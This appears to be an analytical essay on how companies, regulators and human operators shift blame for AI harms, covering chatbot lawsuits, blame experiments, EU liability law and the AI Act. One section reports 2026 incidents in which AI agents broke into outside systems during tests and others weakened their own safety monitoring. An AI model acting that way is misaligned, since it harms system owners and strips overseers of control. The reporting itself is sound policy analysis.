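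In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and argued that any role the product played was due to misuse. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited both using ChatGPT for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

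Terms of use are a form of what Hood calls individualization, since each user accepts the risk by clicking a button. They may count for less in court than they appear to, because in California misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is hardly extraordinary for an unhappy teenager to confide in a chatbot. The 100 warnings OpenAI cites are evidence that its safeguards did something, but they also make the danger harder to call unforeseeable, since the system had apparently detected it repeatedly.

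The courts have not yet decided whether the defence works. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 1 December. The families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

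### The case for the companies

Some users set out to cause harm, and a company that blames them may be right. In a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the facts are as OpenAI describes them, the gunman is far more to blame than the company. Calling OpenAI's reply blame avoidance does not help establish whether it is true.

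Users who make innocent mistakes can bear some responsibility too. A lawyer who files a brief without reading the cases a chatbot cited has neglected a professional duty, even if the chatbot was defective. If companies always paid in full, users would have less reason to take care. Companies might also resort to what Hood calls abstinence and stop their chatbots from discussing illness or suicide at all, even with people it would help.

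These arguments are strongest when the company could not have seen the danger or done anything about it. Unlike a knife manufacturer, which does not know what its customers do with the knives, a chatbot company processes every message and can program its system to stop, alert somebody or change the subject. Closer monitoring would, however, reduce users' privacy. Who was hurt also matters. Moffatt could have clicked a link, but the Munich publishers had not agreed to any terms and could not have prevented the error by being more careful.

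### How people divide the blame

Ordinary people's judgments partly support the misuse defence. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants gave a user who told an AI to hack bank accounts an average blame score of 86.7 out of 100, and gave the AI 47.4. When the AI itself chose to hack, they gave the user 49.7 and the AI 73.7.

A further experiment added the developer, which had either skipped its safety tests or run them and ignored the results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both cases, with no significant difference between the two. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user, significantly so in the version where the AI had chosen to hack. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, so blaming the AI did not lead people to excuse its developer.

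The researchers also split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame score fell from 49.7 to 28.2, even though participants rated each party separately. This seems to be a small-scale example of the problem of many hands. But the two groups came from separately recruited samples, and the split story had no developer, so the result does not show that a complicated product protects the company that makes it.

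Courts cannot assign blame to an AI, because it is not a legal person and cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom people blame instead. They gave each of 199 American mock jurors two stories about harms such as a faked kidnapping or deleted business data, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

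One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The juror's second answer was 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. The company's share would have risen to 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI's. Many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault, so on a loss of $100,000 this change would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

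How often blame shifted to the victim or the user depends on the benchmark. One benchmark assumes that the company should take on all of the AI's fault when the AI is removed from the list. By that standard, some of the AI's fault shifted to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. A more neutral benchmark divides the AI's fault among the company, the victim and the user in proportion to their original shares. By that standard, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share in 27 per cent of cases. Even this figure may be too high, because some people change their numbers whenever they are asked again, and no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

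The jurors assigned shares of fault, not damages, but in the last round a calculator showed them what those shares would mean in money. Some also learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least half to blame. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make negligent deployers and users each liable for the victim's full compensation without tempting jurors to invent fault. The victim could then collect from the deployer if the user had no money. This would not help when jurors shift the AI's fault to the victim.

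### Laws that close off these defences

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from scapegoating it by arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law would therefore block the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but OpenAI could still argue that a user misused ChatGPT.

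The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive reaches further for the harms it covers. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Several of its provisions correspond closely to Nissenbaum's barriers:

- **Many hands:** when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. A third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.
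- **Secrecy:** courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to comply. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.
- **Disclaimers:** a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive.

A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Manufacturers can also still use a version of the "bugs" excuse. In most cases they escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a lost refund or a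 damaged reputation, so neither Moffatt nor the Munich publishers could have used it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, and both companies had to explain why. In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Anthropic published an account of three break-ins by its Claude models on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. These dates do not prove that Anthropic was quicker, since a fair comparison would start from the day each company discovered its breaches. A delay of about three months is long for the owner of a breached system, who cannot limit the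 damage before learning of it. The delay is still poor evidence of motive, because a company may be investigating the breach rather than hiding it.

Anthropic attributed the break-ins, which happened during cybersecurity tests, to two causes. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI was less definite about two other incidents, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that OpenAI thought "benign" over-persistence was a possible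 cause but had no satisfying explanation. That account concerns different agents from those in the Medicare breach and does not explain that breach.

When a company calls its own model reckless, the finding also counts against the company because it trained the model, though the company might seem to be using the computer as a scapegoat. A misconfiguration would count against the company less, because a wrong setting is easier to fix than a model's tendency to ignore evidence.

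## Human reviewers and compliance rules as protection from blame

Organisations that use AI often have a person check the system's output, and the law increasingly requires them to. The reviewer may catch errors, but is also someone to blame when an error gets through, even if the system gave the reviewer little chance of stopping it.

### The human who takes the impact

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by leaving the nearest human operator to take the blame. Automation takes over most of the control, but the operator remains formally responsible. When the system fails or hands back control, the operator has little time, information or recent practice. The press and investigators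 then find a human error close to the accident, and the technology appears to have worked.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. A junior pilot raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed.

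French investigators listed the design of the warnings and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not on this aircraft. Elish also criticises the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover always counts as the pilot's failure. The pilots did make a basic error that they had time to correct, but Elish argues that people who mostly monitor a machine lose skill and attention, which makes such errors more likely. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

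She also writes that a moral crumple zone can arise accidentally or intentionally. The concept describes where blame ends up, so finding one is not evidence that anyone was avoiding blame.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the backup driver behind the wheel. The driver that night, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

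The safety driver could probably have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB's full report, nothing would have blocked her view when Herzberg was 350 feet away, and an alert driver can stop from 45 mph in roughly 200 feet on a dry road. Records showed a television show streaming to her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

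But Uber had made such a lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it stopped putting a second operator in each car so it could run more cars. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

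Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor's office did not explain why. But prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because removing the second employee had made a crash inevitable.

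Tempe fits Elish's concept only in part. Vasquez decided whether to watch the road, and deserved some blame for not doing so. She did not design the braking system or decide how many people should sit in the car, and nobody faced criminal charges for those choices. This may be because an individual's lapse is usually easier to prove in criminal court than a company's. There is also no evidence that Uber put her in the car to take the blame. The car needed a driver because the software wasn't ready to drive alone.

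### When the machine takes the blame instead

In some of the experiments on delegation, people blamed decision-makers less when they relied on a machine. This finding is compatible with Elish's account because the experiments mostly concern the person who chose to use the machine, while Elish describes the person left to supervise it. A police chief who buys a system might get less blame for its errors than for the chief's own, while the officer who operates it gets more.

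Elish also discusses the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose operators escaped blame. The technicians had no way of noticing the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down.

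These cases suggest that an operator is most likely to be blamed when they had a duty and an apparent chance to intervene, and when the accident makes the news before experts have examined the design. People are more likely to blame the machine when it plainly malfunctioned and no operator could have known. A few famous accidents are weak evidence for these patterns, however. In the Therac-25 case, blaming the machine didn't protect the people behind it, since patients sued the manufacturer.

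### Green's case against human oversight rules

Laws can put many more people in this position. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made without any human involvement, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that staff can use their own judgment, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

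All of them assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that most research contradicts this. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Explanations of an algorithm's output can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

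If human reviewers can't do the job, requiring them makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets an agency promote the algorithm as better than its staff, then blame the staff for not overruling it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The system's suppliers also blamed the operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A detective who relies on such a match is careless, but only the department's leaders could decide whether to use the system.

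Defenders of human review can reply that much of this evidence concerns bad review, and that reviewers may do better with enough time, the relevant information and the power to overrule. Green cites some support for this view, including evidence that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a child-welfare screening tool, and that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. But the judges already had the power to overrule, and explanations are a form of information, so the three conditions look necessary but not sufficient.

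Green's deeper objection is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict more accurately than staff, and then ask the same staff to check them. The objection is weakened by the fact that a reviewer who is less accurate on average may still know something about a case that the algorithm doesn't. An agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors among their cases and counting how many they catch, much as airports test X-ray screeners with images of fake weapons. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

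### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Reviewers may also have their own reasons not to overrule a system. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. The six doctors still made the final decisions, but the five finance workers had to explain loan decisions that software had made. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. Two branch managers thought the software had missed the context of bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. Such knowledge makes a human reviewer useful, but the managers had little opportunity to apply it under this system.

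The five workers in management could depart from the AI's recommendations, but the system's output was the default. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This is protocolization from the reviewer's side, because agreeing with the system is the safe procedure. It suggests that useful review also requires that reviewers face no more blame for wrongly overruling the system than for wrongly agreeing with it.

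Other research from 2026 reports similar findings. Lee and colleagues cite *Caught in the Loop*, by Özdemir and colleagues, which found that front-line supervisors absorb accountability for algorithmic outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić found that workers had to defend AI decisions they had not made. Lee and colleagues drew each role mainly from one industry, so industry may explain some of the differences between roles. Their interviewees described awkward conversations with customers and colleagues, not discipline or dismissal.

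### Defensive regulation

Regulators face a similar imbalance. Weaver's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which can err by approving a harmful drug or by withholding a useful one. The victims of a harmful drug are easy to identify, and so is the agency that approved it. Patients who die while a useful drug is under review seldom know that it would have saved them. An agency that fears blame will therefore require more proof of safety than it would if its aim were to save the most lives.

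Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 lives if it is safe and kill 1,000 people if it is not. An agency that counts only lives should approve it if the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. If the agency expects nine times as much blame for a death it caused as for one it failed to prevent, it will approve the drug only if the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. It will withhold drugs with a 10 to 50 per cent chance of harm, although approving them would save lives on average.

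Such an agency is reducing its own exposure to blame even though more people die as a result, which can look like aversion to risk. In *Processes of risk and blame in a police organisation*, a study of a British police force, Farrow (2024) draws the same distinction, arguing that many activities people call risk-averse are really blame avoidance. The imbalance can change if the people who go without a product organise. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the drug agency's headquarters, and the agency made experimental treatments available sooner.

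### The EU AI Act as a policy strategy

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit and policing, requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated content, and does not regulate most other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must document how the system works, check that it meets the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment"), and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

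These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties, including human oversight, are unchanged. The law firm VdA and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, give the other new dates.

| Duty | Applies from |
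|---|---|
| Original bans, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Documentation, conformity assessment and human oversight for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
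| The same duties for AI built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties can protect companies through protocolization, because a company whose system causes harm can point to a completed assessment. Technical standards also involve some herding. The Act presumes that a system built to official European standards meets the requirements they cover, so a company that follows them is doing what its competitors do and is harder to single out.

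The authorities gain protection from blame too. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so no official has to approve these systems the way a drug agency must approve a drug. If a system causes harm, the authorities can say that the company vouched for it. Human oversight could also turn the employees assigned to it into moral crumple zones. The Act addresses part of Green's criticism by requiring that overseers be able to override the system and be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

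### Records as shield and as evidence

In the Tempe case, Uber had a written ban on using phones at the wheel, which made Vasquez look like an employee who had broken a clear rule. But NTSB investigators also obtained documents showing that Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It had retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew about the problem before the crash. Uber recorded managers' checks of the videos only when they found an infraction, so it could not document how often they checked, and this gap helped expose its weak supervision.

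A record protects a company best when it shows only that somebody completed a procedure. It is more useful to investigators when it includes what people knew and why they went ahead, and when outsiders can demand to see it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years and give it to the authorities on request. Courts hearing liability claims can also order disclosure. A regulator can cite the same documents to prove that it demanded precautions, unless they show that it ignored a warning.

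Disclosure may also change what people write down. Hood (2007) argues in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* that efforts to make government more open can have no effect or backfire when officials are trying to avoid blame. The same could happen in companies, where an engineer who expects investigators to read a risk assessment has a reason to leave out doubts. Detailed rules about the document's contents would limit this, but they could not make anyone volunteer a suspicion.

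### Other explanations for the Act

The Act could protect companies and authorities from blame, but this does not establish why lawmakers adopted it. A simpler explanation is proportionality, since the costliest duties apply where AI can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty. Lawmakers who mainly feared blame would lightly regulate harms that are serious but hard to notice. Proportionality better explains why the high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring, where a rejected applicant may never learn that the software was at fault.

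The EU's aim of building a single market explains much of the AI Act's paperwork. A single set of rules lets a company sell the same system in all 27 member states, and the EU used conformity assessments and common standards for toys and machinery long before it regulated AI. Officials may also have wanted credit for the Act. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission calls it the "first-ever legal framework on AI" and presents Europe as a global leader. Officials trying to escape notice would be unlikely to promote the Act this way, though they could claim credit now and rely on its procedures to protect them from blame later.

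The 16-month postponement of the main safeguards is the hardest fact for the blame-avoidance reading to explain, because lawmakers who mainly feared blame for harmful AI would not have delayed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the official aims as reducing the regulatory burden and fixing implementation problems. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, points to the talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Industry pressure would explain the delay well. Lawmakers may instead have feared blame for a weak economy more than blame for AI harms, but a theory that can explain both strict rules and their postponement predicts very little. The new ban on intimate images resembles Weaver's bandwagon strategy, because hardly anyone would oppose it,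 but a sincere wish to stop the harm would have produced the same law.

Overall, proportionality and market-building explain the Act's design better than blame avoidance does. None of this evidence tests the lawmakers' motives directly.

The survey of German and Swiss municipal officials by Hemesath and colleagues comes closer to testing motives, though these officials would use AI rather than regulate it. Besides the experiment on delegating decisions that could provoke a backlash, it asks officials to choose between AI systems that differ in several features at once, so the researchers can estimate how much fairness or efficiency officials would give up for protection from blame. They are also testing whether officials with heavy workloads prefer less human accountability, and whether support for human review depends on which group of citizens the decision affects. If officials want human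 review mainly for groups that attract public sympathy, they may fear complaints or simply care more about those groups.
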